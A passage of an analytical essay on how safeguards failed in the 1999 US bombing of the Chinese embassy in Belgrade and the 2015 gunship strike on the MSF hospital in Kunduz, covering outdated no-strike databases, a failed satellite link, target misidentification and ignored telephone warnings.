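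According to the officials, the American map of 1992 showed no building where the 1997 map showed an unlabeled one. So a large building had gone up in the previous few years, and the mapmakers did not know whose it was. Records are likely to be out of date for a building like that, and a reviewer who had compared the two maps might have asked who had moved in.

### Better data or a second source

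In testimony to the House intelligence committee, Hamre and Tenet agreed on what had happened but differed on how far better databases could solve the problem.

Hamre called the no-strike concept "fundamentally sound" and blamed the poor upkeep of its databases. Staff already compared the list every day with the strikes planned for the next two days, and he thought this would give the right answers if someone supplied current data. He thought some of that data would be easy to find, remarking that half the time one could look things up on people's home pages. His view implies that the safety of any check built on such data depends largely on paying for upkeep. Someone would also have to measure how current the entries are, since otherwise nobody could tell whether to trust the check.

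Tenet said that keeping databases current for cities around the globe was "impossible". If he was right, some entries will always be out of date, and nobody will know which. An empty search is then never enough to clear a target, however fast the search or large the database, and the user needs a second source that does not depend on the same records. Tenet wanted that source to be people who knew the city. The CIA's station chief, the defence attaché and others would have to look at each target there and sign off on what the satellite picture showed.

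Hamre doubted that somebody with local knowledge could look at every target in a large war. American forces had handled 2,000 strikes a night against Iraq in 1991, he said, and such reviews would be much harder on that scale. He did agree that people with local knowledge should help to compile the no-strike list.

Hamre and Tenet disagreed less than their strongest phrases suggest. Hamre asked only for the most up-to-date information "to the maximum extent feasible", and Tenet also called accurate databases critical. They differed over how to handle the errors that remain despite these efforts. Tenet's position seems stronger, because even a diligent clerk takes some time to record a site's move, and a strike can happen before the entry is made. Hamre's objection still stands, though, and a check that depends on scarce experts may lapse when the number of targets rises.

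The committee was less willing to accept impossibility as an explanation for Belgrade. Hamre had given the example of a hostage crisis in a country he could not find on a map, with special forces due there within 18 hours. Representative Nancy Pelosi answered that Yugoslavia was "a place where we had made a decision to go in". She added that one agency had said its database was deficient because Yugoslavia had the lowest intelligence priority. Tenet "vehemently" disagreed and said the Balkans had been in the top tier for the last few years. Pelosi replied that, in that case, the state of the database was another cause for alarm.

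Her colleague Tim Roemer raised the point again, saying that the main agency responsible for collecting the data had reported a low priority until a few months before the bombing began. Tenet then said that the Balkans had ranked very high for political and military intelligence, but that he did not know whether database production had ranked equally high and that this needed looking into. This distinction may reconcile the two accounts.

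Pelosi's objection limits what Tenet's argument can excuse. Nobody can keep records current for every city in the world, but the United States had chosen this one and had been bombing Yugoslavia for more than six weeks when it hit the embassy. A capital has few enough embassies for officials to check them all by telephone. Schools, clinics and churches are harder to check because there are far more of them, no diplomatic list covers them, and a government under attack may not say where they are. An official at the May briefing made a similar point, reminding reporters that the no-strike list had to cover all of these as well as embassies. Tenet's pessimism is reasonable for such sites, even in a city the attacker has picked in advance.

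## Kunduz: how a correct entry failed to reach the aircraft

Central Command added the Kunduz hospital to its no-strike list on 28 October 2014, eleven months before the strike. Major General William Hickman, who led the US military's investigation, found that the listed position was correct. The hospital had not moved, so Tenet's worry about outdated records did not apply, but the crew that fired on it had no copy of the list on board.

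### Who had the hospital's position

Taliban fighters attacked Kunduz on the evening of 27 September 2015 and controlled most of the city a day later. MSF sent its non-essential staff home and arranged for the others to stay at the hospital because it expected large numbers of wounded, as Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network recounts in *MSF Investigation*. The parties to the conflict had already agreed with MSF to respect the hospital's neutrality. On 29 September MSF sent the coordinates of its four sites to several recipients in the American and NATO commands, and the UN's humanitarian office also sent them.

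These messages gave the Americans no new information about the hospital, but the other three sites were not yet on the list. Staff added them only on 23 October, 24 days after MSF's message and 20 days after the strike. The strike may well have prompted the additions. The delay shows that during the battle a charity's warning could reach several headquarters without anyone adding the sites to the list. If MSF had opened the hospital only that autumn, it would probably have been missing from the list on the night of the attack.

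General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, confirmed in his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) that his headquarters had received the hospital's coordinates and passed them down. The coordinates can be traced from his headquarters almost to the aircraft.

| Place | What people there had | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command | The entry of October 2014 | It stayed in a database that the crew could not readily consult |
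| US Forces-Afghanistan, Kabul | MSF's message of 29 September | Staff sent the coordinates to subordinate headquarters |
| The crew's operational headquarters, Bagram Airfield | The coordinates and access to the list | Nobody made sure that the crew had them |
| An operations centre | A sheet of paper with the hospital's coordinates, at least two days before the strike | An officer remembered seeing it when he came on shift |
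| US special forces in Kunduz | Nothing | They did not know that MSF had a hospital in the city |
| The gunship | Nothing | An email with the list never arrived |

The officer's memory of the sheet of paper comes from the investigation's files, which The Washington Times (2016) reviewed. MSF had kept the hospital open because of the fighting. According to the same files, however, the Green Beret major who commanded the American ground force in the city told investigators he found it unthinkable that any essential service was still working in that area after so much fighting.

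Central Command had listed the hospital and Kabul had forwarded its coordinates, so each could fairly say it had done its part. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's rules, in the edition issued that December, commanders are to send the list down through every level, but they can comply without learning whether a particular crew has received it. The US Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette From the Medecins Sans Frontieres (MSF) (Doctors Without Borders)*, a set of training slides about the strike, asks trainees to discuss who is responsible for ensuring that everyone knows the no-strike list, but gives no answer. After the Belgrade strike, officials were similarly vague about who should have reported the embassy's move.

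U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* understates the problem when it says that the crew lacked "ready access" to the database during the strike. There had been at least three opportunities to load the list, send it or read it to the crew before the gunship reached Kunduz.

### Plans that left out the list

The first opportunity to use the no-strike list came days before the flight, when the Green Berets and the special operations task force above them drew up a concept of operations for retaking Kunduz. This is a plan setting out what each unit will do and with what support. The planners could have downloaded the list from several sources, according to The Washington Times, but nobody put it into the plan, and commanders approved the operations without it. The investigators wrote that the list was "available but not considered".

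The omission mattered more in Kunduz than it would have in Belgrade, where staff had weeks to search the databases around a target they already had. The Afghan special forces told the American commander only on the evening of 2 October that they meant to clear a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security, Afghanistan's intelligence service, that night. They asked for air support, and he agreed to have it on standby. Nobody could have assembled and reviewed a full target folder in a few hours. When a target comes up that late, somebody must already have identified the city's protected places and given their locations to the people who will choose the target and fire on it.

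The Washington Times reports that staff loaded the plan onto the gunship's computers. If the plan had included the no-strike list, they would have loaded the hospital's coordinates with it, and the later failures would have mattered much less.

The planners were working in poor conditions. American special forces had flown to Kunduz at short notice, and one soldier told investigators that the convoy left its base without clear guidance on its task or on what would count as completing it. The team then stayed in the city longer than intended. Earlier air attacks in support of the same force had gone well, at least for the troops they protected, so no recent accident had prompted the planners to look for missing information. But they only had to copy an existing list, without discovering or verifying anything about the hospital themselves.

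Campbell listed the planning and approval process, and the lack of "a single system to vet proposed targets against the no-strike ...", among the failures that contributed to the strike but did not cause it. Without such a system, a check depends on someone remembering to make it. Campbell's distinction is reasonable if "cause" means whatever led the crew to the wrong building, since no planner directed them to it. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the hospital was hit. The no-strike check exists partly to catch cases where people have mistaken one building for another, so its absence explains why this mistake was not caught.

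### The early launch

Before a normal flight, the crew would have had a mission briefing and collected the current mission materials, including the locations of no-strike sites. On the evening of 2 October, they took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, without a briefing or the no-strike list. According to the US Department of Defense's slides, they had the ground force's radio frequency, call sign and approximate coordinates.

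According to the slides, leaving with so little was "not unusual", because staff would send the rest electronically during the flight. This seems sensible in an emergency, since soldiers under attack may not be able to wait an hour for a briefing. But after a hurried launch, the satellite link has to deliver the whole list, rather than update one already on board as it does on a scheduled flight. If the link fails, the crew has no older copy to use.

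A commander could easily underestimate the danger, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one flight in ten leaves in a hurry without the list, and that the link fails on one flight in 20, hurried or not. Then one flight in 200 has no list. That may sound tolerable, but crews mostly hurry because troops are in trouble, and those are the flights on which they are most likely to fire. Suppose they fire on half of the hurried flights and on one in 20 of the others.

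- Flights on which the crew fires: (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.095
- Flights on which the crew fires without a list: 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025

Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 0.026, so the list is missing on roughly one in 38 of the flights on which the crew fires. That is over five times the rate for all flights, and an audit that counted every flight would not show this higher rate.

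Accounts differ on what the emergency was. Campbell said the gunship launched early for another fight but turned out not to be needed there, and commanders diverted it in the air to support the special forces in Kunduz. Hickman's report does not mention a diversion. According to Defense Daily's *Faulty Radio Communication Contributed to Deadly C-130 Attack on Afghan Hospital*, the aircraft was answering a call from the special forces commander on the ground all along. If Campbell was right, the reason for skipping the briefing no longer applied by the time the crew began work over Kunduz, and someone could have used the time to give them the information they had missed, though no account describes anyone doing so.

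### What the satellite link carried

The gunship's main data connection was a satellite link in the Ku band, a range of microwave frequencies. The crew used it to exchange email and text messages with headquarters and to receive mission data. It also carried live video from the aircraft's cameras to people on the ground.

Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There's More To The Story* (2016) reports that the antenna began to fail almost as soon as the aircraft took off, while the US Department of Defense's slides place the failure during refuelling. Hickman's report puts the failure at 9:09 p.m., about five hours before the crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m.

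The no-strike list and the video feed depended on the same antenna, so one fault removed two safeguards that would look separate on a diagram of the system. According to Defense Daily, General Votel explained that the satellite radio would have brought the crew information about no-strike areas and let them send video to the ground. Someone at headquarters who knew the city might have recognised the hospital in that video even if the crew had no list.

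Staff emailed the aircraft the mission data its crew had missed. According to The Washington Times, the email included the no-strike list with the hospital's location. The email never reached the crew, and the sender did not find out because they did not use another channel to ask whether it had arrived.

The broken antenna explains only why one email failed. By the time it broke, planners had already left the no-strike list out of the plan, and the crew had taken off without loading it. With either copy on board, the crew could still have known where the hospital was after losing the link.

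### Voice radio and a request from the crew

The crew still had radio contact with the JTAC, who directed their fire from Kunduz, and with their headquarters at Bagram, which they called a minute before firing. Either the crew or the headquarters could have used the radio link between them to make up for the missing email.

Headquarters could have read the list aloud to the crew. This is slow, and one wrong digit can move a site by hundreds of metres, but the crew could have read each position back to catch mistakes. If the list for Kunduz had 60 entries and each took 30 seconds to read and confirm, it would have taken half an hour. The crew spent more than an hour watching the compound they later attacked.

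The crew could have checked for protected sites near their target without having the whole no-strike list. They had the coordinates of the intended target, the security service's headquarters, and could have asked Bagram whether any protected site stood within 500 metres of it. A correct search would have returned the hospital, about 400 metres away. The crew would then have known, before anyone told them to fire, that a large hospital was close to their target, and could have asked for its coordinates. According to the US Department of Defense's slides, the crew could have requested and received more information on the way to Kunduz.

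Asking the JTAC would have achieved less. The crew spoke to him about the target more than to anyone else, but the ground force did not know of the hospital, so he could not have given them its location. He could have passed the question to headquarters if somebody had thought to ask it. A working radio is therefore a useful fallback only if the person at the other end has the missing data.

The published accounts don't explain why nobody used the radio for this. Perhaps neither side had a clear reminder that the list was missing. The crew must have known that the link was down, but they couldn't tell from that which messages had failed to arrive. The sender knew which data the crew needed but may have assumed that it had arrived.

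Asking for the no-strike list looks easier in hindsight than it was. When the crew reached Kunduz, they had to deal with what they took to be a missile attack, and they were supporting exhausted troops in a city where fighting had gone on for days. It is understandable that they did not think of a list they had never seen. That is a reason to make the request part of a procedure, so that it does not depend on somebody remembering it under pressure.

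### When silence looks like reassurance

The failed email illustrates a general weakness of systems that send a message only when there is something to warn about. A user who receives nothing cannot tell whether the area is clear or the system has stopped working. Household smoke alarms have the same problem, which is why many chirp when the battery runs low.

People at either end of the link to the gunship could have made this mistake. A sender who gets no reply to an email may assume that the crew has read it and has no questions, and a crew that gets no warning about protected sites may assume that none are nearby. A map that marks such sites will show no marks if none are nearby, but also if nobody has loaded the list.

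In Belgrade, staff ran a search and got an empty result because the embassy's record was wrong. In Kunduz the crew had no list to search. The two failures call for different warnings, so a check needs to distinguish at least three results:

- **Match:** the list has an entry at or near the target.
- **No match:** the list is present and has no such entry.
- **No check:** the list is missing or the search did not run.

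Many simple designs report only the first and treat everything else as permission to continue. This can easily happen when a program stores the no-strike sites in a table. If the table fails to load, a search of the empty table will finish without an error and find nothing, and the program will treat that result as permission to continue even though it has not checked any sites.

An acknowledgement solves part of this problem. The sender asks the crew to confirm that they have the list and to report its date and number of entries, and treats silence as a failed delivery. The date shows whether the copy is current, and the count shows whether it is complete. If headquarters sends 60 entries and the crew reports 41, both know that something has gone wrong. If the sender in the Kunduz case had required this reply, they would have discovered the missing email while there were still hours to replace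 it.

An acknowledgement early in a flight does not show that the link still works later, when headquarters may have new sites to add. To detect a later failure, engineers use a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, which a system sends even when it has nothing new to report. If headquarters sent a short message every ten minutes with the date of the current list, the crew would know soon after a failure that they could no longer rely on updates. They would still have to keep the last copy they received, and somebody would have to decide how old it could be before they stopped trusting it.

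The harder decision is what a crew should do when the answer is "no check". A rule against firing without a list would protect hospitals, but a broken antenna could then leave soldiers without help. A commander might reasonably make an exception for troops in immediate danger, and the Joint Chiefs' instruction allows rougher methods when time is short. The case for an exception was weak in Kunduz. The crew had watched the compound for over an hour without seeing anyone who appeared armed, and headquarters could have radioed them the hospital's position during that time.

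## Kunduz: how the crew fired without checking the building's position

The gunship's crew watched the MSF hospital for more than an hour before opening fire at 2:08 a.m. They had the correct coordinates of their intended target, the headquarters of the Afghan security service. They fired on the hospital because they had stopped using those coordinates to decide where to aim.

### A field where the target should have been

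The Afghan special forces gave the coordinates to the American commander on the ground, and the JTAC radioed them to the aircraft. The crew entered the coordinates, and the aircraft's system directed them to an open field, according to Central Command's account, quoted by the American public radio station Red River Radio (2016).

The likely reason was the aircraft's own position. When it arrived over Kunduz, the crew took evasive action against what they judged to be a shoulder-launched missile. The Washington Times (2015) reported that this moved the gunship 8 miles from its orbit. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's training slides, the sensors could not accurately track the coordinates at this angle and distance.

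The effect of a camera's pointing error grows with distance, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an aircraft flies at 5,000 metres and its camera points a quarter of a degree too high. If the target is 5,000 metres away across the ground, the camera points at a spot about 44 metres beyond it. If the target is 13,000 metres away, or roughly 8 miles, the line of sight meets the ground at a much shallower angle, so the same error puts the spot about 170 metres beyond it.

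The hospital was about 300 metres from the field and about 400 metres from the security headquarters, so the field and the headquarters must have been at least about 100 metres apart. The error over Kunduz was probably at least that large.

An empty field was an unlikely target, so seeing one warned the crew that the coordinates might be wrong or the sensors might be pointing at the wrong place. If they suspected the coordinates, it made sense to ask for other information about the target, but if they suspected the sensors, they needed to fly closer and enter the same coordinates again. They first treated the coordinates as the problem and asked the JTAC for a physical description that would "walk" them to the target.

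### Confirmation from a man who could not see the building

After some discussion over the radio, the crew picked out a large complex 300 metres south-west of the field and asked whether it was the target. Richard Sisk reports in *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* that they were told 15 seconds later that it was the correct compound.

The JTAC could see neither the hospital nor the security headquarters. He was with the American team at the provincial governor's compound, about 400 metres from the intended target, and his portable video receiver was not working. He had to interpret what the Afghan force told him and pass it on. Fifteen seconds left little time to ask the Afghans the crew's question and get a considered answer, so he may well have replied from what they had already told him. The Washington Times, which reviewed the investigation files, reported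 that he was on his first mission and used improper radio terminology.

The crew did not know that he could not see the target, so "affirmative" would have sounded to them as if he were looking at the same building. He could properly have confirmed only that their description matched the Afghans' description. If they had asked whether he could see the compound, they would have learned that his confirmation was not based on seeing it.

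For the next ten minutes the crew discussed the mission and watched nine people walking about, none of whom carried a weapon. They asked for confirmation again and were told that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the people in it were hostile. This may have been true of the security headquarters, but the crew applied it to the hospital. When two people use "the compound" for different buildings, asking who is inside will not expose the mistake, because an honest answer about one building will be taken as a description of the other.

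The aircraft's fire control officer was uneasy about the order. He saw no threat and suggested attacking only the people outside, but the JTAC insisted that the crew destroy the compound. The officer's suggestion might have saved the patients indoors, but it would still have killed people on hospital grounds. He was questioning how much of the target to destroy, and the crew could not learn from the answer whether they had the right target.

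### The second look

The gunship later returned to a suitable orbit, and the operator of its television camera entered the original coordinates again. This time the system worked, and the camera showed the real security headquarters, which was 480 yards (about 440 metres) from the hospital according to The Washington Times. Red River Radio reports that the operator warned that the crew might have the wrong target and suggested that the other building was the right one.

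The crew now knew of two compounds, and only one was at the coordinates they had received, which should have settled the matter. They could have read the position of each to the JTAC and asked which matched his. Instead, the discussion turned to what the target looked like. The description was of a compound with an outer wall, an arched gate and a T-shaped building, and the crew thought the hospital fitted it. According to U.S. Central Command, they then pointed the aircraft's weapons back at the structure they had seen first. The operator did not press his point.

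According to the training slides, the description could have fitted numerous structures in Kunduz. For example, if that part of the city had 300 walled compounds, the outer wall would rule out none of them. If one in three had an arched gate, 100 would remain, and if one in ten of those had a main building that looked T-shaped from the air, ten would remain. A crew already looking at one of the ten would find that everything matched and would have no reason to look for the other nine.

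The crew did not have to choose among ten compounds, however. They had to choose between two, and for that purpose only the differences between the two mattered. Probability theory has a rule for this:

odds after the description = odds before it × (chance of hearing this description if the headquarters is the target ÷ chance of hearing it if the hospital is the target)

If the Afghans would have described either compound in these words, the fraction is 1 and the description doesn't change the odds. Suppose instead that the description fitted the hospital twice as well as the headquarters, so the fraction is one half. Suppose also that the crew had little faith in the coordinates after the episode with the field, and put the odds at only 10 to 1 that the building now under them was the headquarters. The description would lower the odds to 5 to 1, still clearly in favour of the headquarters.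 It would have had to fit the hospital ten times as well to make the odds even.

The JTAC's earlier confirmations probably influenced the crew more than the description did. But those confirmations came from the same relayed account, so the crew was in effect counting one source several times, as the reviewers of the Belgrade target had done with their databases.

It is also unclear who first mentioned the T shape. According to the training slides, the JTAC passed on the intent to strike a T-shaped building. Sisk quotes the crew asking the JTAC to "Confirm it is the T-shaped building" and getting the reply "You are clear to engage." If the crew first described what they saw and the JTAC agreed, the detail came from the hospital itself, and checking the hospital against it would be circular validation again. The reply Sisk quotes also gave the crew permission to fire without confirming which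 building to hit.

Looking longer or more carefully would probably not have helped the crew identify the hospital. They saw no markings in the dark, and the hospital's staff had laid their flag flat on the roof. The investigators found no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily have seen at night. The building's location was therefore the crew's best evidence of what it was.

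### The requested coordinates and the aim point

The ground force had requested a strike at the position of the security headquarters, but the crew's aim point was on the hospital. The two positions were about 400 metres apart, whereas in Belgrade they had been the same, so checking one would have given a different result from checking the other.

| Comparison | Result | Needs the no-strike list? |
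|---|---|---|
| Requested coordinates with the no-strike list | No listed site at the target; the nearest, the hospital, is about 400 metres away | Yes |
| Aim point with the no-strike list | The hospital is at the aim point | Yes |
| Aim point with the requested coordinates | The two are about 400 metres apart | No |

If the crew had carried the no-strike list and searched it for protected sites within 200 metres of the coordinates they received by radio, they would have correctly found none. That result would have cleared a strike on the security headquarters, but the crew might have treated it as clearance to strike the other building they were about to fire on.

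Even the wider 500-metre search that the crew could have requested from Bagram would not have shown that their guns were pointing at the hospital. In a city, it is not unusual for a hospital to be 400 metres from a target.

Only a check on the aim point could have shown that the crew was about to fire on a protected site. Such a check is valid only for one location, so the crew must repeat it whenever they aim at another building. Over Kunduz they changed targets at least twice, first when they chose the complex instead of the field and again when they switched from the real headquarters back to the complex.

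The comparison in the last row of the table would have caught the mistake without any list or the satellite link, because both positions were available on the aircraft. The JTAC had given the crew the intended target's position, and they could evidently work out the position of the building they were aiming at, since they later sent the hospital's coordinates to Bagram.

Measurement error is too small to explain the gap between the requested coordinates and the building the crew fired on. Suppose the coordinates were accurate to 10 metres and the camera, from the closer orbit, to 44 metres. Combining these errors in the same way as in a damage estimate gives √(10² + 44²), or about 45 metres. The gap was almost nine times as large. Even with the camera's 170-metre error from the wider orbit, the combined error is about 170 metres, less than half the distance between the buildings.

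The crew had a warning of this kind from the beginning. They knew that the complex was 300 metres from the field where their own system had placed the requested coordinates. So either the coordinates were wrong by some 300 metres or the complex was not the target. The JTAC's quick confirmation allowed them to go on without finding out which. Doctors Without Borders later complained that the hospital seemed to have been hit because it was "the closest large building to an open field", The Washington Times reported. Based on the official account, that is a reasonable summary of how the crew first chose it.

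The ground commander, a Green Beret major, could have made the comparison too. He had the correct coordinates, but he never asked the crew for the position of the building they were circling, and he authorised the strike without having seen the building. When investigators pressed him on this, he relied heavily on where he expected the Afghan force to be. He testified that since he expected them to go along a certain road, "that's where I expected the fire to come from".

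His team had been in combat for more than 70 hours, according to The Washington Times, and tired people make poor guesses about what others can see. A routine of reading the aim point back over the radio would have been easier for them than the long discussion of gates and building shapes. The crew reads out the coordinates of the building in their sights, and the person on the ground checks that they match the ones he sent. He can do this without seeing the target or knowing the city.

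### The position reaches headquarters

About a minute before firing, the crew gave their headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. For the first time that night, one headquarters had both the real aim point and the no-strike list. Staff there also had the hospital's coordinates from MSF's message. General Campbell said the staff did not realise that the coordinates they had just received matched a site on the list.

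One reason may be that two correct positions for the same site seldom have the same digits. Suppose the list gives the hospital's main gate as 51230 metres east and 64870 metres north on a map grid, and the crew reports the middle of its main building as 51184 east and 64911 north. Only the first two digits of each number match, though the positions are about 62 metres apart. On a large site they plainly refer to the same place, but somebody searching a printed list for the crew's numbers would not find them. If the list were in latitude and longitude, the two entries would look nothing alike. A computer can calculate the distance to every entry in less than a second, but somebody has to give it the coordinates.

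Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the crew was asking headquarters for clearance. According to the training slides, headquarters acknowledged a call that the gunship was "going hot", meaning about to fire, and until then the staff had assumed the mission was going well. Headquarters only had to acknowledge a notice, whereas a request would have made the crew wait while somebody at Bagram searched the no-strike list. The minute that passed was long enough for a computer to search the list, but gave very little time to a person who first had to realise that a search was needed.

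The same slides include a question for trainees about whether the aircraft, the ground force or headquarters has primary responsibility for identifying a target. The slides do not answer it, and the people involved in Kunduz appear not to have settled it either. The crew relied on a controller who could not see the target, and the ground commander relied on the crew, who did not know what they were looking at.

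### The firing and the findings on conduct

The crew fired 211 rounds, first at the T-shaped main building and then at groups of people running from it. The attack lasted about 30 minutes according to U.S. Central Command's times, 30 minutes and nine seconds according to Sisk, and 29 minutes according to a 2015 Washington Times report. The American team, a few hundred metres from the security headquarters it meant to destroy, assumed that the gunship was hitting that building and waited for a damage report. The firing stopped only after hospital staff telephoned for help and their message passed through several levels of command.

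Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. He found that neither the people who requested the strike nor those who carried it out took the appropriate steps to verify that the building was a legitimate military target. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to check what they are about to hit, whether or not anyone knows it is a hospital. The crew circled for an hour and could have compared the two sets of coordinates in that time.

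CENTCOM reported that the investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Senior commanders chose administrative measures, including letters of reprimand, retraining and one officer's removal from command. They did not treat the strike as a war crime, reasoning that the term is typically reserved for intentional attacks on civilians or protected places.

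## Warnings by telephone before and during the strikes

In both cases, someone with no part in the formal check telephoned the military to say that something was wrong. A CIA officer called the task force in Naples three days before the Belgrade embassy strike and again on the day, but the calls had no effect. In Kunduz, MSF began calling 11 minutes after the gunship's first round. Those calls stopped the firing, but by the American account it took 19 minutes.

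### The officer who remembered another building

Tenet told Congress that the CIA officer came across the FDSP nomination by chance. Targeting was not his job, but he remembered seeing a few years earlier that the FDSP's headquarters was a block away from the nominated building. He started looking for the people who had prepared the nomination.

On Tuesday 4 May 1999 he telephoned the officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. He said he believed the headquarters was a block away and was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support him, but he did not pass it on before he left for training on 6 and 7 May, though he seems to have had all of Wednesday to do so. His silence is easier to understand because he did not yet know the building was on a target list and thought he was correcting a file. Tenet put the silence down to "a variety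 of circumstances" and did not say what they were.

He returned to his office on the afternoon of Friday 7 May and learned, to his surprise, that the attack was planned for that night. He called the man he had spoken to on Tuesday but could not reach him. Another officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way. Midnight in Belgrade is 6 p.m. in Washington, so if he was calling from CIA headquarters he had six hours at most, and probably much less. Commanders could still have recalled the bomber, but he would have had to persuade one of them.

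### What Naples heard

Accounts of Friday's call differ. According to Tenet, the officer tried to explain that the building might not be the FDSP headquarters. The officers in Europe said they took him to mean that it might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate FDSP target. The committee's chairman, Porter Goss, said its staff had interviewed the caller and the people he called, and that the problem so far looked like simple miscommunication.

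That is believable, because "this may not be the headquarters" can mean two things. The building might be another FDSP office, which would make the strike less valuable but still lawful, or it might have nothing to do with the FDSP, which would leave no reason to bomb it. Someone in Naples could have asked what the building was, if not the headquarters, to find out which the caller meant. He could not have answered. He never suspected an embassy, and by Tenet's account he thought it might be "some other unidentified building", but nobody had approved an attack on an unidentified building in a capital city.

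Tuesday's conversation may have made Friday's harder to follow. Hamre described Tuesday's as "a very mechanical exchange" about the label on the target folder. Anyone in Naples who had heard about it could easily have assumed that Friday's call was also about the label.

Representative Michael Castle asked whether the system could make room for a person with "coincidental knowledge", though he was not suggesting that just anybody should be able to stop a strike. Hamre replied that the military already gave people lower in the chain of command the authority to stop a strike, but not to start one. Senior officers had used that authority several times during the campaign when odd information came in late. He said the headquarters also had it on 7 May, but nobody there felt that the caller was presenting evidence of something "genuinely amiss".

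There was therefore a way to stop the strike, and it had worked for other targets. Hamre's examples involved late evidence that seemed to conflict with guidance everyone understood, such as the rules behind the no-strike list. The word "embassy" would surely have been enough to stop the strike. But the officer was only unsure which building was which, and could not point to anything the rules prohibited striking.

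Delay alone might not have saved the embassy either, because a second search of the same databases would have given the same answer. To learn more, the staff in Naples would have needed the information that the officer found on Tuesday evening, or help from somebody who knew the street.

### What a rescue would have proved

Representative Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, said the officer and those he contacted came "tantalizingly close" to discovering the mistake. But he argued that a successful call would not have shown that the system worked. The databases and reviews would have been no better, and the next misplaced target would have passed the checks unless somebody else happened to remember something.

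A warning that stopped the embassy strike might even have hidden the problem. Hamre's tally of more than 900 targets would then have included no known case of a target located in the wrong building. The near miss might have led to an inquiry, but it would hardly have brought the director of the CIA before an open hearing to explain how his agency maintains its databases.

Dixon went further and called the officer's actions irrelevant to finding and correcting the faults in targeting, but he seems to be wrong. The officer knew what he knew by luck, which an organisation cannot arrange. But luck does not explain why his doubt stayed among working-level staff for three days and never reached anyone senior, and an organisation can do something about that. Tenet himself complained that no one "came upstairs" to ask whether to turn the strike off, and he told Castle that people with knowledge should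 be able to come forward.

### The calls from Kabul and New York

MSF's callers knew which building they meant. MSF (2015) published a log of its calls and text messages that night, in local time. The table adds U.S. Central Command's times for the start and end of the firing.

| Time | Who contacted whom | Message or reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2:08 | | The gunship opens fire (American account) |
| 2:19 | MSF in Kabul to Resolute Support, the NATO mission | An airstrike has hit the hospital |
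| 2:20 | MSF in Kabul to the International Committee of the Red Cross | The same |
| 2:32 | MSF in Kabul to the UN's civil-military liaison | The strikes are continuing |
| 2:32 | MSF in New York to a Defense Department contact in Washington | Report of the airstrikes |
| 2:38 | | The ground commander halts the firing (American account) |
| 2:45 | UN liaison to MSF | The information has gone through "several channels" |
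| 2:47 | MSF in Kabul to Resolute Support | One member of staff dead, many unaccounted for |
| 2:50 | MSF in Kabul to the Afghan interior ministry | The official says he will contact ground forces |
| 2:52 | Resolute Support to MSF | "I'm sorry to hear that, I still do not know what happened" |
| 2:56 | MSF in Kabul to Resolute Support | The airstrikes must stop; heavy casualties suspected |
| 2:59 | Resolute Support to MSF | "I'll do my best, praying for you all" |
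| 3:04 | MSF in Kabul to Resolute Support | The hospital is on fire |
| 3:09 | UN liaison to MSF | Has the firing stopped? |
| 3:10 | MSF in New York to the Defense Department contact | Another call about the airstrikes, repeated at 3:14 |
| 3:13 | MSF in Kabul to the UN liaison | The firing has stopped |
| 3:15 | UN liaison to MSF | NATO and Afghan commands in Kabul and the north have the information |

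The two accounts give conflicting times for the end of the firing. By their own times, the Americans stopped it 19 minutes after the first call. If it went on until MSF reported the end at 3:13, they took 54 minutes. MSF's review estimates that the attack lasted about an hour, and some of its staff put it at an hour and a quarter. When the American report came out, MSF (2016) asked how anyone could reconcile it with these estimates. The people sending the messages were in Kabul and New York and may have heard late that the firing was over, so the log is weak evidence for the exact minute. The estimate of an hour is harder to dismiss because it also draws on people who were in the compound.

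If the American times are right, only the four calls up to 2:32 can have helped to stop the attack. Even with the shorter delay, the crew would have fired about 130 of its 211 shells after MSF's first call, assuming a steady rate of fire.

### Nineteen minutes

U.S. Central Command attributes the delay to the fighting around Kunduz, which at first made it unclear who was firing on the hospital. Messages then passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground realised that the gunship was hitting the hospital and stopped the attack. The investigators judged that several American personnel took inadequate steps during this period.

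The confusion about who was firing is only a partial excuse. MSF reported an airstrike from its first call, and the Taliban had no air force. The people taking the calls should have thought to ask early on which friendly aircraft were firing in Kunduz, even though they might have wondered whether people under fire could tell an aircraft's shells from artillery.

To answer that question, someone had to look up the hospital's coordinates and compare them with the places where aircraft were firing. Searching that night's missions for the word "hospital" would not have found the gunship, because the callers spoke of the MSF hospital while the troops and crew spoke of a Taliban-held compound, which they believed they were attacking.

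The headquarters at Bagram already had the locations of both the hospital and the gunship's aim point, but MSF's log records no call to Bagram. MSF may not have known that Bagram was running the aircraft, or may not have had a phone number for the headquarters.

MSF's main contact was at Resolute Support, NATO's mission to train and advise Afghan forces. The United States also ran its own mission, Freedom's Sentinel, which included counter-terrorism, and General Campbell commanded both. Clark points out that an aid organisation could easily assume that a contact in one covered the other. Official spokespeople also confused the two. In August 2015 a Resolute Support spokeswoman told the Afghanistan Analysts Network that a base the Taliban had attacked near Kabul belonged to the NATO mission. Two days later the Defense Department announced that a soldier killed there had served in Freedom's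 Sentinel.

Clark concludes from the text messages that Resolute Support had no power to stop the strike and was out of the loop. She wrote before the Americans published their timeline. By that timeline, the firing ended 14 minutes before the contact wrote "I still do not know what happened" and 21 minutes before the contact promised to do their best. The texts therefore cannot show that Resolute Support was unable to stop an attack in progress. They do support her conclusion that it was out of the loop, since it seems nobody had told MSF's contact that the attack was over.

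The man who could stop the gunship was in Kunduz. The Afghan special forces who had requested the strike might have noticed that the security headquarters was still standing, and MSF asked how many warnings they gave the American commander or the JTAC. A warning from them would not have had to go through Kabul or Washington, where it was just after six on a Friday evening when MSF called at 2:32 a.m. Kunduz time.

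### What each warning needed

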